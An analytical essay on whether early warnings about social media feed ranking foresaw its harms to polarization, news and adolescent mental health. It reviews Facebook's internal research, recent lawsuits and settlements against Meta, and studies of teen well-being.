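Even a mild preference for people with the same interest can greatly increase the separation between communities. In an example with twelve people and three topics, Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson scored this separation from 0, where everybody belongs to every community, to 1, where no two communities share a member. The score was 0.49 when people accepted any contact, and 0.84 when each person reserved one of two contacts for somebody with the same interest.

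The model predicts that the internet will divide people only if they want narrower company than their town provides. If they want more variety, it predicts the reverse. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson pointed this out and added that no outcome was inevitable. They had no measurements of what people wanted.

They did notice that software might do the choosing. They wrote that filters could act for people without their knowledge, and cited Firefly, a website that recommended music by comparing users' tastes. They also expected advertisers and news writers to pick words that would get past the filters. But they discussed no particular rule for ordering items, so their warning reaches the second of the five levels of anticipation, a named mechanism. A social network could also have calculated their separation score from its own records, which is part of what the fifth level requires.

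### The Daily Me and the filter bubble

Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, made the worry famous in his book *Republic.com* (2001). He expected people to use the internet to build a "Daily Me", a personal newspaper containing only what they had chosen. Psychologists had found that like-minded people who discuss a subject tend to end up with more extreme views than they started with, and Sunstein thought the internet would produce such discussions on a huge scale. He also looked at 60 political websites and found that 35 linked to like-minded sites and only nine to opposing ones, according to a review by the law professor Powe (2003), *Disease and Cure?*

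In the book, readers do most of the filtering themselves. By 2007 Sunstein had come closer to describing ranking. In *Sunstein on the Internet and Political Polarization*, an essay that the University of Chicago Law School reprinted, he observed that other people could now build your Daily Me for you, using what "people like you" tend to like. He also described a 2005 experiment in which about 60 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discussed civil unions, affirmative action and a climate treaty in groups of five or six from the same city. After 15 minutes, their anonymous answers were more extreme in almost every case, and members of the same group disagreed with each other less.

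Sunstein gave three reasons. People in such a group hear mostly arguments for their own side, they want the others to think well of them, and agreement makes them more confident. He expected the results to include "mutual suspicion" and "unjustified rage". This resembles what political scientists call affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. However, the experiment measured policy opinions after a short in-person conversation, so it couldn't show how many people would end up in such enclaves online, or how they would feel about their opponents after years in them.

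An engineer planning a feed in 2009 could easily have come across this argument, which *The Internet* (Shaw, 2009) presented to readers of *Harvard Magazine* that March. The engineer could also have found well-qualified people who rejected it. Powe cited data showing that most users went to mainstream websites. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar, replying to Sunstein in *Cynicism and Choice*, expected that letting people choose their own news would help democracy by empowering them, and pointed out that the old media had hardly offered a wide range of views either. In *Different Media*, Ronald Jacobs accepted the danger at the fringes but noted that militias and white supremacists had recruited successfully without the internet.

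Sunstein retreated a little in an afterword to the paperback. He called the internet good for democracy on balance and, as Powe reports, maintained that he had only described what could happen, which is a kind of forecast that is very hard to get wrong.

Eli Pariser, an activist, was the first of these writers to blame a ranking choice. He published *The Filter Bubble* in 2011 and discussed it that spring in the Democracy Now! interview *Eli Pariser on “The Filter Bubble”*. He had made friends with conservatives on Facebook, then noticed that they had disappeared from his feed. He believed Facebook had hidden them because he clicked more often on links from progressives. He asked why a company that only wants clicks would ever show people something that makes them uncomfortable. He also complained that the "like" button made news of the war in Afghanistan less visible, because it is easy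 to like a friend's marathon but awkward to like the tenth year of a war.

This is a third-level warning because an engineer could act on it. Pariser proposed a remedy, an "important" button beside the "like" button. His evidence was thin, consisting largely of his own feed and the results two friends got when they searched Google for "Egypt" during the uprising there. One friend's top ten links included nothing about the protests.

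Researchers who looked for filter bubbles mostly found weak ones. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, three Facebook scientists, reported in 2015 that ranking removed only a small part of the opposing news that users' friends had shared. Ross Arguedas and colleagues reviewed the literature for Oxford's Reuters Institute in 2022 and concluded that echo chambers were much less common than people assumed. *Pointing at the Wrong Villain*, a Los Angeles Review of Books essay on the third version of Sunstein's book, said the problems with his assumptions had only become more obvious.

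Feeds could still have made politics more hostile in some other way, which later experiments have tested. Pariser thought a feed designed to maximize engagement would keep people comfortable, whereas Liu and Dean blame Facebook's 2018 change for making people angry. The difference matters because a company that took Pariser's advice in 2011 would have shown its users more posts from the other political side, and if it had chosen those that drew the most comments, it might have increased hostility.

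### Lonely teenagers, before and after Facebook

The early research on mood was much more careful. In *Internet paradox*, Kraut and colleagues (1998) followed 169 people in 73 households through their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more became lonelier and more isolated. Carnegie Mellon News (2001), the newspaper of the team's university, called the effects "small but reliable". Gross, Juvonen and Gable (2002) recount that teenagers were the most vulnerable group.

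The team explained their findings in a Q&A published by the Markle Foundation. They had recorded actual internet use because people's own estimates contained a lot of error. They had also measured mood more than once, which let them check whether lonely people simply went online more. Kraut had been "shocked" by the result, since these families mostly used the internet to talk to people. He suspected the trouble was that easy chats with strangers replaced evenings with friends and family. He also doubted that the result would hold in a different era or with different services.

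He was right to doubt it. *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002) reported on 208 of the same people after three years and found that the harm had faded. In a new group of 406 people, who had bought a computer or a television in 1998 or 1999, those who used the internet more generally did better. Extraverts and people with plenty of support gained most, while introverts and people with little support tended to do worse. Kraut told Carnegie Mellon News that the internet had become a better place since 1995. Kraut may be right, and the first result may have been true only of 1995, but that still made it a poor guide to 2009.

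It could even have misled the managers of a social network. In 1998 Kraut advised building services that support existing friendships, and he praised some school-leavers who had set up mailing lists to keep in touch after they went to college. Facebook began as nearly that kind of service. By 2007 several studies of adolescents had found no link between time online and loneliness or depression, and there was some evidence that talking to strangers was harmful while talking to friends helped. A manager who had read all of this would probably have felt reassured.

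On March 28, 2011, O'Keeffe and Clarke-Pearson published the warning that got the headlines. Writing for the American Academy of Pediatrics in *The Impact of Social Media on Children, Adolescents, and Families* (2011), they said researchers had proposed a new phenomenon called "Facebook depression", which they defined as depression that develops when young people spend a great deal of time on social media and then begin to show classic symptoms. This warning hardly goes beyond the first level. The only mechanism they offered was that the "intensity of the online world" might trigger the depression.

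The psychologist Davila (2011) challenged the claim within days, pointing out that two of her articles, which the pediatricians had cited, contained no data on Facebook. She and a colleague had interviewed 83 girls aged about 13 and found that those who discussed their problems more with friends had more depressive symptoms. When a reporter asked how this might apply to social networking, Davila speculated, and newspapers printed the speculation as a finding. O'Keeffe's defence was that Davila had given interviews on the subject. Collier (2011), in *‘Facebook depression’ claim is research-challenged*, quotes O'Keeffe conceding in a radio-style interview that there was no evidence "whatsoever" of ordinary teenagers becoming clinically depressed from time on Facebook. A summary for family doctors, Hauk (2012), *AAP Releases Clinical Report on the Impact of Social Media*, records that the pediatricians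 had used no system for rating evidence and described no literature search.

Facebook may still have been harmful. In *Facebook Use Predicts Declines in Subjective Well-Being in Young Adults*, Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2013) texted people five times a day for two weeks and found that the more participants had used Facebook, the worse they felt at the next text. The pediatricians may turn out to have been partly right, but their 2011 sources gave them little reason to think so.

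O'Keeffe and Clarke-Pearson sorted most of the risks into four groups: other young people, unsuitable content, poor understanding of privacy, and advertisers. They didn't include the order of posts. They also mentioned lost sleep in only part of one sentence, though it was a better warning, because a safety engineer could have traced it to a reward for viewing time.

### Newspapers without advertisers

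In March 2009 the internet scholar Shirky (2009), in *Newspapers and Thinking the Unthinkable*, told publishers that no general model would replace the one the internet had just broken. He argued that the expense of printing presses had kept competitors out, so advertisers had to pay a town's newspaper to reach its readers. Once everyone could use the internet, Wal-Mart, a law firm hiring a secretary and a boy selling his bike no longer needed the paper, and they had never intended to fund its reporting from places like Baghdad.

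Paul Starr, a sociologist at Princeton, made a related argument in *The New Republic* the same month. He feared that politicians would become more corrupt once advertising no longer paid for reporters to watch them.

Both men were describing a decline already under way, which made it much easier to be right. LSE's *Thinking the Thinkable* (2009), a reply to Shirky, notes that he accused newspapers of failing to see how badly the internet would hurt their business, not of failing to see it coming. His complaint concerns the fourth level, the size of the harm, but he gave no figure either.

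Neither man's argument depends on ranking. Advertisers would have left even if every website had listed its posts chronologically. The warning about distribution came later. Pariser said in 2011 that a few large companies were becoming "the new gatekeepers", with less accountability than editors. From about 2014 Emily Bell, a former *Guardian* executive who runs a journalism centre at Columbia University, argued that publishers were losing control of how their work reached readers. By then many publishers relied on Facebook for visits to their sites.

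### Keeping score

| Prediction | Blamed on | Level reached | How it has held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, 1997 | Internet, with some attention to filters | 2 | Undecided, since it depended on people's tastes |
| Kraut and colleagues, 1998 | Internet | 2, plus a measured effect | Faded by 2002 |
| Sunstein, 2001 and 2007 | Internet, later recommendations too | 2 | Enclaves rarer than he feared; hostility undecided |
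| Shirky, 2009 | Internet | 2 | Right about advertising |
| Starr, 2009 | Internet | 2 | Undecided |
| O'Keeffe and Clarke-Pearson, 2011 | Time on social media | 1 | Unsupported as stated; wider question disputed |
| Pariser, 2011 | Ranking | 3 | Bubbles weaker than he feared; right about gatekeepers |
| Bell, from 2014 | Platforms, including their ranking | 2 | Right about dependence; size disputed |

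On a strict count, two of the eight predictions have held up well, both about news. The main claims of Kraut's team, the pediatricians and Pariser were wrong or badly overstated. The other three predictions are undecided. A more generous reader could rate Sunstein higher for expecting rage, or Pariser for what he said about gatekeepers, but it would be hard to count much more than half of the eight as successes.

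The omissions are more striking than the errors. Nobody on the list said how large an effect a change in ranking would have. Except for one remark by Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson about wording that gets past filters, nobody predicted that publishers and parties would adapt to the weights, as they do in the engineer's scenarios. Nobody warned newspapers in 2009 against becoming dependent on a feed.

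### Could a manager in 2009 have picked the right ones?

Suppose the manager of the social network collects every published warning about the internet and wants to know which to take seriously. Choosing the ones with the best evidence would have led her to Kraut's team, who had measured real use over time, rather than to Shirky, who had written an essay. Nearly all the warnings have a believable mechanism, so requiring one would not help her much. If five of her 40 warnings are sound, and this test passes those five along with 20 others, four out of five of the warnings she acts on will be mistaken.

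Agreement among experts wouldn't have helped with politics, because they disagreed. The only test that would have worked is whether the harm had already begun. That test picks out Shirky and Starr, but it can't identify harms in advance.

She would also have known how often people had said such things before. The psychologist Amy Orben describes the pattern in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). A new technology spreads among the young, as radio did before the Second World War, and parents and politicians become alarmed. They turn to scientists, who start almost from nothing because they treat each technology as a new problem. Good evidence takes years to gather, and by then attention has moved to a newer technology. Powe joked about a similar pattern in worries about democracy in 2003. After listing a dozen supposed threats to it, from voter apathy to Rush Limbaugh, he remarked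 that a couple of decades earlier people had worried about too few sources of information, and now they worried about too many.

Managers can reasonably conclude from this that alarm by itself is weak evidence, but not that the next alarm will be false. In Orben's account, researchers often abandon the old question without settling it, so the panic over radio doesn't count as a clear false alarm. Kraut mentioned in 1998 that other researchers had found effects of television similar to those he had found for the internet, so some of the people who worried earlier may have been right.

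There is still a reasonable case that people foresaw these harms. Sunstein and Shirky reasoned from well-established facts, such as how like-minded groups behave and who paid for newspapers, and they published before most of the events in question. By 2007, Sunstein had noticed that software could build a like-minded enclave for its user.

However, everyone on the list is there because three effects later became famous. If politics had grown calmer after 2009, people would now be quoting Iyengar on how choice empowers citizens, and few would remember Sunstein's warnings. The table leaves out forecasts that nobody remembers, and most of those were presumably wrong, so the real success rate is probably lower than two in eight.

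The second case seems stronger for young people, because the best research available in 2009 suggested little cause for concern. It is weaker for news, although Shirky foresaw the effect of the internet, not of the order of a feed. On politics, the manager of 2009 had a serious argument to consider, but she had no idea how large the effect would be and no published warning about changing the order of a feed. Managers at Twitter and Instagram in 2016, and at Facebook in 2018, had such a warning in Pariser's book.

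Facebook was also better placed to check Pariser's prediction, because it could compare millions of feeds while he could compare two friends' searches. When he raised the matter with one of Facebook's engineers, the engineer said that they loved finding clever ways to get people to spend more minutes on the site, and that civic responsibility was a much more complicated problem.

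## What did the companies' own research show, and did courts find the harm foreseeable?

When Pariser's book came out in May 2011, Facebook already had the means to test whether its feed affected people's feelings. It ran such a test for one week in January 2012, leaving some emotional posts out of the feeds of 689,003 people and counting the emotional words in what those people wrote. Adam Kramer, a data scientist at Facebook, and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014).

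Some users saw fewer posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. Depending on the user, each emotional post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being left out of the feed on any one visit. For comparison, other users' feeds omitted a similar share of posts picked at random.

People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote, and about four more negative words in every ten thousand. The first difference was a fiftieth of a standard deviation, and the second was smaller. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect, which was about as small. Kramer and his colleagues argued that even effects this small would add up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day at Facebook's scale.

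Words are a poor measure of mood, since someone may write "congratulations" less often because fewer friends have announced anything. Still, the experiment linked a change in what the feed displayed to an outcome other than engagement, and it gave the direction and size of the effect. This is the fourth of the five levels of anticipation, and none of the outside critics reached it.

The reaction was furious, mostly because the researchers hadn't asked users' permission. The journal published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* about informed consent and the chance to opt out, but didn't retract the paper. Kramer wrote on his Facebook page that the team had wanted to find out whether friends' cheerful posts made people feel left out, and that the paper's benefits might not have justified the anxiety it caused. A manager could easily have concluded that publishing this sort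 of research was a mistake.

### Extremist groups and angry comments

In 2016 Monica Lee, a sociologist at Facebook, found extremist content in more than a third of the large German political groups she examined on the site. She reported that 64 per cent of all joins to extremist groups came through Facebook's recommendation tools. *The Wall Street Journal* published her findings in May 2020. A spokeswoman replied that Facebook had learned a lot since 2016 and was no longer the same company.

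The 64 per cent is the share of joins to extremist groups that came from recommendations, not the share of recommended groups that were extremist. Some of the people who joined would have found the groups anyway. If recommendations also accounted for 60 per cent of joins to gardening groups, then the tools helped extremist groups recruit about as much as they helped gardening groups. Facebook could stop recommending extremist groups without settling any of this. It stopped recommending political groups to Americans before the 2020 election and later made the change permanent. Lee's finding is only indirect evidence about feed ranking, because these tools suggested groups to join and didn't order the feed.

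Facebook presented its 2018 change to the feed, meant to promote "meaningful social interactions", as a response to research on well-being. In December 2017 two of its researchers, David Ginsberg and Moira Burke, wrote that people tended to feel worse after reading passively and better after exchanging messages and comments with friends. The following month Facebook announced that it would favour posts that started conversations. It also had a commercial reason for the change. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that comments and other interactions had been falling during 2017.

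The leaked documents show a weight of one for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a substantial comment, with adjustments for how close the people were. Before those adjustments, three angry-face reactions and one long rebuttal counted as much as 45 likes.

*The Washington Post* reported in 2021 that when Facebook gave emoji reactions their weight of five in 2017, an employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied that this was possible. The employee identified a mechanism and traced it to a ranking choice, so the warning reaches the third level, and it may be the best foresight in the record. The warning didn't cover what publishers or political parties might do.

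In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a Facebook executive that a BuzzFeed list of things almost all white people are guilty of saying had done extremely well because readers fought about it in the comments, while his staff's gentler work on animals and self-care struggled to find readers. In April 2019 Facebook's researchers recorded similar complaints from European political parties. One Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80 per cent, and it blamed Facebook's new ranking.

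Peretti had traffic to lose, and a party that has turned nasty has a reason to blame an algorithm. The results of Facebook's changes to its own weights are harder to dismiss. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and poor-quality news. The company cut the weight of the angry reaction in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing material and were as active as before, so Facebook apparently hadn't needed the weight it had kept for three years.

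Facebook replied that any formula invites some people to exploit it, that it employed a team to catch them, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. All of that may be true, but it answers the claim that the change caused America's political divisions. Facebook's own researchers had made a narrower claim, that the change had unhealthy side effects on posts about politics and news. Liu and Dean's diagnosis of a company that didn't foresee how writers would respond fits these documents well, except that at least one employee had foreseen some of it.

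### One in three of which girls?

In 2019 and 2020, Instagram's researchers surveyed teenagers about their well-being. *The Wall Street Journal* published some of the results in September 2021. According to one slide, which became famous, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls.

The figure refers to girls who had already said they had a problem with body image. Of those, 32 per cent said Instagram made it worse, 22 per cent said it made it better and the rest noticed no effect. In a school of 1,000 girls where 400 had such a problem, 128 would say Instagram made it worse, or about one in eight of all the girls, and 88 would say it made it better.

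Among the small group of teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13 per cent of the British and 6 per cent of the Americans traced them to Instagram. Facebook calculated that they made up about 1 per cent of everyone who took the survey. If these teenagers were right about the cause, the same share of all Instagram's teenage users would still be a very large number of children.

It is hard to know whether they were right. People aren't especially good at telling what has made them unhappy, and Facebook objected that the surveys couldn't establish causes. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems on the slide, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. But a girl's opinion that Instagram helped with her loneliness is no better as evidence than her opinion that it harmed her body image, so Facebook couldn't rely on the favorable answers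 while dismissing the unfavorable ones.

The surveys covered Instagram as a whole, including friends' photos, strangers' comments and the number of likes under a post. The researchers did warn that the Explore page, where a ranking algorithm picks posts from strangers, could lead a user deep into harmful material. But the survey percentages don't measure the effect of that ranking.

### A week without Facebook

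In 2020 scientists at Facebook (now Meta) worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study code-named Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The result became public in November 2025, when lawyers for American school districts quoted internal documents in a court filing, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

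The lawyers allege that Meta then cancelled further work and decided that bad publicity about the company had tainted the answers. One researcher insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that keeping quiet would be like a tobacco company hiding what it knew about cigarettes. The filing also alleges that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs relied on "cherry-picked quotes".

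The complaint about the method has some merit. People who quit Facebook know they have quit, and those who have read for years that it's bad for them may expect to feel better and report that they do. Independent studies in which people give up social media have the same weakness. But Facebook already knew a way around it, because in 2012 it had changed people's feeds without telling them, so their expectations couldn't affect the result. A similar experiment with questionnaires, and this time with general consent to take part in research, would have answered the objection and tested ranking directly. Project Mercury compared using Facebook with not using it, so even a perfect version couldn't have separated the effect of the order of posts from the effects of everything else on the site.

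### How long the signals took

| Change | Earliest internal signal now public | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's feed, September 2006 | Emotional contagion experiment, January 2012 | More than five years |
| Instagram's ranked feed, 2016 | Surveys of teenagers, 2019 | About three years |
| Weight of five for emoji reactions, 2017 | Employee's warning, 2017 | Months at most |
| "Meaningful social interactions", January 2018 | BuzzFeed's complaint, autumn 2018 | Less than a year |

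Project Mercury came two years after the 2018 change and 14 years after the feed began, but it didn't test either specifically. The delays also depend on when somebody chose to look. BuzzFeed could see the effects in its own figures and knew whom to email. A 14-year-old who sleeps badly doesn't report it to an executive, so the company learns about her only if it asks, and the first known surveys of this kind came three years after Instagram began ranking posts. The hypothetical engineer of 2009 could have predicted that teenagers would be less likely than publishers to report problems.

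All these documents reached the public through people who were looking for problems: Frances Haugen, a former employee who copied thousands of pages, then journalists, then plaintiffs' lawyers. If a company runs 200 studies of features that have no effect on mood, then by the usual statistical standard about five will appear to show harm by chance, and another five a benefit. A lawyer will quote the five that appear to show harm, and hindsight bias will make them seem more convincing than they did at the time.

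A company can also keep damaging evidence out of the record by cancelling a study, telling staff to stop writing things down, or fighting to keep papers sealed. Meta asked the court to strike the documents in the school districts' filing. The documents therefore establish what some employees knew on certain dates, but not what the company's research as a whole showed.

### What "foreseeable" means in court

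In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her injury. Foreseeability bears on both duty and causation. A court considers whether a reasonable company in the defendant's position would have recognized this general kind of risk. For example, a shopkeeper who leaves a floor wet needn't have foreseen which customer would slip or which bone she would break.

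That is a fairly low standard. A company could meet it at the first or second level of anticipation by recognizing that a feed that is hard to leave may harm a child, even if it had no idea how many children would be harmed or how badly.

The size of the risk matters more when a court decides how much care is reasonable. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula. A defendant is negligent if

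*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Say that closing the feed to teenagers at night costs a company $2 per account each year, and that a serious case of depression counts as a loss of $50,000. If the open feed causes one such case per 10,000 accounts each year, *P* × *L* is $5 and the company should close it. If it causes one per 100,000, *P* × *L* is 50 cents and the company may leave it open. The loss and the mechanism are identical in both cases, and the verdict depends on a number that nobody had.

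Juries rarely do this arithmetic. A judge usually tells them to consider what a reasonably careful company would have done, and they do so after meeting the person who was hurt, which makes hindsight bias more likely.

### K.G.M. v. Meta

The first such case to reach a jury was in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known by her initials, K.G.M., started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026), she blamed features including recommendation algorithms, autoplay and notifications for her depression, suicidal thoughts and severe body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, as defendants.

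Meta's lawyers pointed to the plaintiff's turbulent home life and argued that none of her therapists had named social media as the cause. YouTube's lawyers said that she had spent about a minute a day on Shorts, the section with the endless scroll. Her lawyers only had to show that the apps were a "substantial factor", even if they weren't the only or main cause.

After more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found that both companies were negligent in how they designed or ran their platforms and that this negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. WPXI's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reports that the jurors also decided the companies had known their platforms were dangerous, or likely to be, for minors and had failed to warn of it adequately. That goes further than foreseeability, which also covers what a company should have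 known. Two of the 12 jurors disagreed throughout, but California requires only nine to agree.

On March 25, 2026, the jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 per cent. Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", and Google said that YouTube isn't a social media site, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge refused to overturn the verdict in June. Both companies had said they would appeal, and by late August Meta was doing so, according to a law scholar's essay in DT Next, *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement*.

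The dates weaken the verdict as evidence about ranking. K.G.M. was nine in about 2015, and Instagram didn't rank its feed until 2016. The Instagram surveys were done when she was about 13. The jury also saw internal papers about bringing in "tweens" and about how often 11-year-olds came back to Instagram. These papers are good evidence that Meta wanted young users and knew it could keep them, but not that anyone had foreseen depression.

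No second jury in Los Angeles has yet decided the same question. The next plaintiff, R.K.C., settled with three of the companies and then withdrew the remaining claims against Meta. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) reports that two more teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., were due to go to trial in early November. Meta settled with K.D.B. on October 30, and Snap, the last defendant, settled two days before opening statements. A settlement saves a company from having its chief executive questioned in public, whatever the merits of the case, so it is very weak evidence about whether a product did harm.

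### What Meta agreed to change

The states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it ensnared young people, misled the public about the risks and collected data from children under 13. Meta disputed the claims and maintained that it had always acted reasonably and lawfully, according to the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026). The trial began in Oakland on August 18, 2026, and the two sides settled eight days later. A federal judge approved the settlement the same day, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026).

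Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Reports of about $18 billion include a separate agreement with Texas, as does the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, notes that roughly 30 per cent of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar terms.

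For users under 18, the agreement requires:

- a daily limit of two hours, which only a parent can lift, and which falls to one hour if rival platforms agree to similar terms
- no access between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent allows it, and no notifications overnight or in school hours by default
- no like counts and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- the option of a feed without personalized ranking
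- an independent auditor, who can take concerns to the attorneys general.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026) also lists prompts for turning off autoplay, and breaks after 15 minutes of continuous use.

Most of these measures limit how long a teenager can spend on the feed. The midnight block comes close to the constraint the engineer of 2009 would have written, that the feed must not keep a young user past the time she meant to stop. Only the optional feed changes ranking directly, and a teenager who doesn't choose it will still see posts in an order picked by an algorithm. According to CyberInsider, the agreement also sets up an independent foundation to study teenagers' well-being with data from users who consent. This term got less attention but may be the most useful for research, because it could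 supply some of the feedback that the ranker has always lacked.

### Is a feed a product or a publication?

Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that some observers think the states obtained by agreement what the Constitution would have stopped them from imposing by law. The same objection applies to the verdict. An endless scroll of blank pages would harm nobody, so a company that pays damages for an endless scroll is paying for the posts in it. American law protects the display of speech, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts as expression, much like an editor's. If a jury may punish those choices whenever a reader becomes unhappy, platforms will hide anything upsetting, including posts that help people.

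The plaintiffs respond that they sued over how the platforms were designed. The judge in K.G.M.'s case told jurors to disregard the content of the posts, because Section 230, a federal law, shields platforms from liability for what their users publish. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 doesn't automatically block claims about design.

The distinction between design and content works well for a notification sent at 2 a.m., which can wake a child whatever it contains, but badly for body dysmorphia, which is hard to explain without mentioning the pictures. Ranking is the most difficult case, because deciding which post comes first is the part of the design most like editing. But the Supreme Court left open whether the First Amendment protection for editorial choices also covers an algorithm that merely responds to users' behaviour, and ranking posts by a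 weighted sum of predicted clicks and comments looks much like that. Until an appeal court rules on the question, plaintiffs' lawyers have reason to base their cases on autoplay and notifications and to say as little as possible about the ranking weights.

A suit over one person's injury also doesn't address polarization or the harm to news. K.G.M. could bring medical records and describe her childhood. Nobody can sue over their share of a country's political hostility, which may hurt someone who has never opened Facebook as much as a heavy user. A newspaper can count its losses, but courts seldom award negligence damages for purely financial harm, and losing advertisers to a competitor is normally part of doing business. Of the three rows in the 2009 engineer's table, the courts have examined only the one the engineer could have found with the narrow boundary. In that case, the jury decided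 about one young woman with a difficult home life and didn't have to decide whether the average teenager would be happier without Instagram.

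## Does social media harm adolescents' mental health, and is ranking the reason?

The jury in Los Angeles decided that Instagram and YouTube had harmed one young woman. Researchers have disagreed for years about adolescents in general, often because they are answering different questions. Some ask whether social media makes certain teenagers more depressed or anxious. Others ask whether it explains why young people's mental health got worse in many countries after about 2012. But a company choosing its ranking weights needs to know whether a teenager would be any happier with the same app, friends and phone if the posts came in a different order.

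The answers could easily differ. Social media could seriously harm one teenager in 50 and barely change average mental health nationally. It could also have caused most of the decline in adolescents' mental health since 2012 for reasons that have little to do with ranking, such as friends no longer going out together.

### Twice the risk, or about as bad as potatoes?

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, and his colleague Zachary Rausch make the best-known case against social media in *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026), a chapter of the World Happiness Report. They consider separately whether social media is safe for adolescents and whether it caused the historical trend in adolescents' mental health, and they blame it on both counts. They ask readers to choose the more probable conclusion, as a civil jury would. They argue that a mistaken restriction would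 make a child wait a few years for an account, while mistaken reassurance could harm the health of millions of children.

That's a sensible standard for a parent, but it's less useful to someone who wants to know how big the harm is, because something can be "probably harmful" and still have a very small effect.

Much of the evidence for harm is testimony. In a survey by the Pew Research Center, 25 per cent of American teenage girls and 14 per cent of boys said social media hurt their mental health, and half of the girls said it hurt their sleep. Parents, teachers and therapists mostly blame social media too. But these surveys, like Instagram's own, can't establish causes.

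Haidt and Rausch also cite a survey of 10,904 British 14-year-olds. Those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to be depressed as those who spent less than one. Sceptics cite a 2019 analysis of more than 350,000 adolescents by the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski. Digital technology use explained only 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being, about as much as eating potatoes did, according to Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media*.

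Heavy users of social media can have twice the risk of depression even when heavy use explains little of the variation in who is depressed. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 teenagers are heavy users, and that 10 of them are depressed, along with 45 of the other 900. The heavy users then have twice the risk, 10 per cent against 5. But most depressed teenagers aren't heavy users and most heavy users aren't depressed, so heavy use explains only 0.4 per cent of the variation. If heavy use caused the whole difference in risk, ending it would prevent 5 of the 55 cases, or 9 per cent. A health minister would be wrong to dismiss that benefit because heavy use explains so little of the variation.

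The two sides also disagree about what to average. In 2022, Jeff Hancock, who had worked on Facebook's emotional contagion experiment, and his colleagues reviewed 226 studies. They found a correlation of only 0.01 between social media use and a broad index of well-being, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The index combined anxiety and depression with social well-being, which social media may improve. Haidt and Rausch point out that the correlation was 0.13 for depression alone and 0.18 for anxiety. They seem to be right that these should be considered separately, since an app that leaves people better connected but more anxious still does harm, even if the two effects roughly cancel out in the average.

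Separating the results is risky because a researcher who looks at enough subgroups will find one with a large effect. Haidt and Rausch can answer that depression in girls who use social media heavily was their concern from the start. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, is one of the firmest sceptics of any effect. In *There Is No Evidence That Time Spent on Social Media Is Correlated*, he and his colleagues pooled 46 studies of young people and found no sign that those who spent more time on social media had worse mental health.

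### Following the same teenagers for years

A survey taken on a single day can't show whether social media makes teenagers depressed or depressed teenagers spend more time on social media. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that when studies find a link over time, it is because young people who already have problems use the platforms more, or differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited don't show this.

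*Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, 2026) combined 153 studies that followed children over time, 69 of them on social media. The average correlation between social media use and later depression was 0.09. If teenagers were split into two equal groups by how much they use social media, about 53 per cent of the heavier users would later have above-average depressive symptoms, compared with 47 per cent of the lighter users.

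Cotton and Gleeson (2026), in *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?*, describe their own review of 37 studies of people aged 10 to 24. They were surprised at how weak the link was. Time on social media explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in anxiety and depression. The two reviews' findings are closer than their headlines suggest, because a correlation of 0.09 also explains less than 1 per cent of the variation (0.09² is 0.008).

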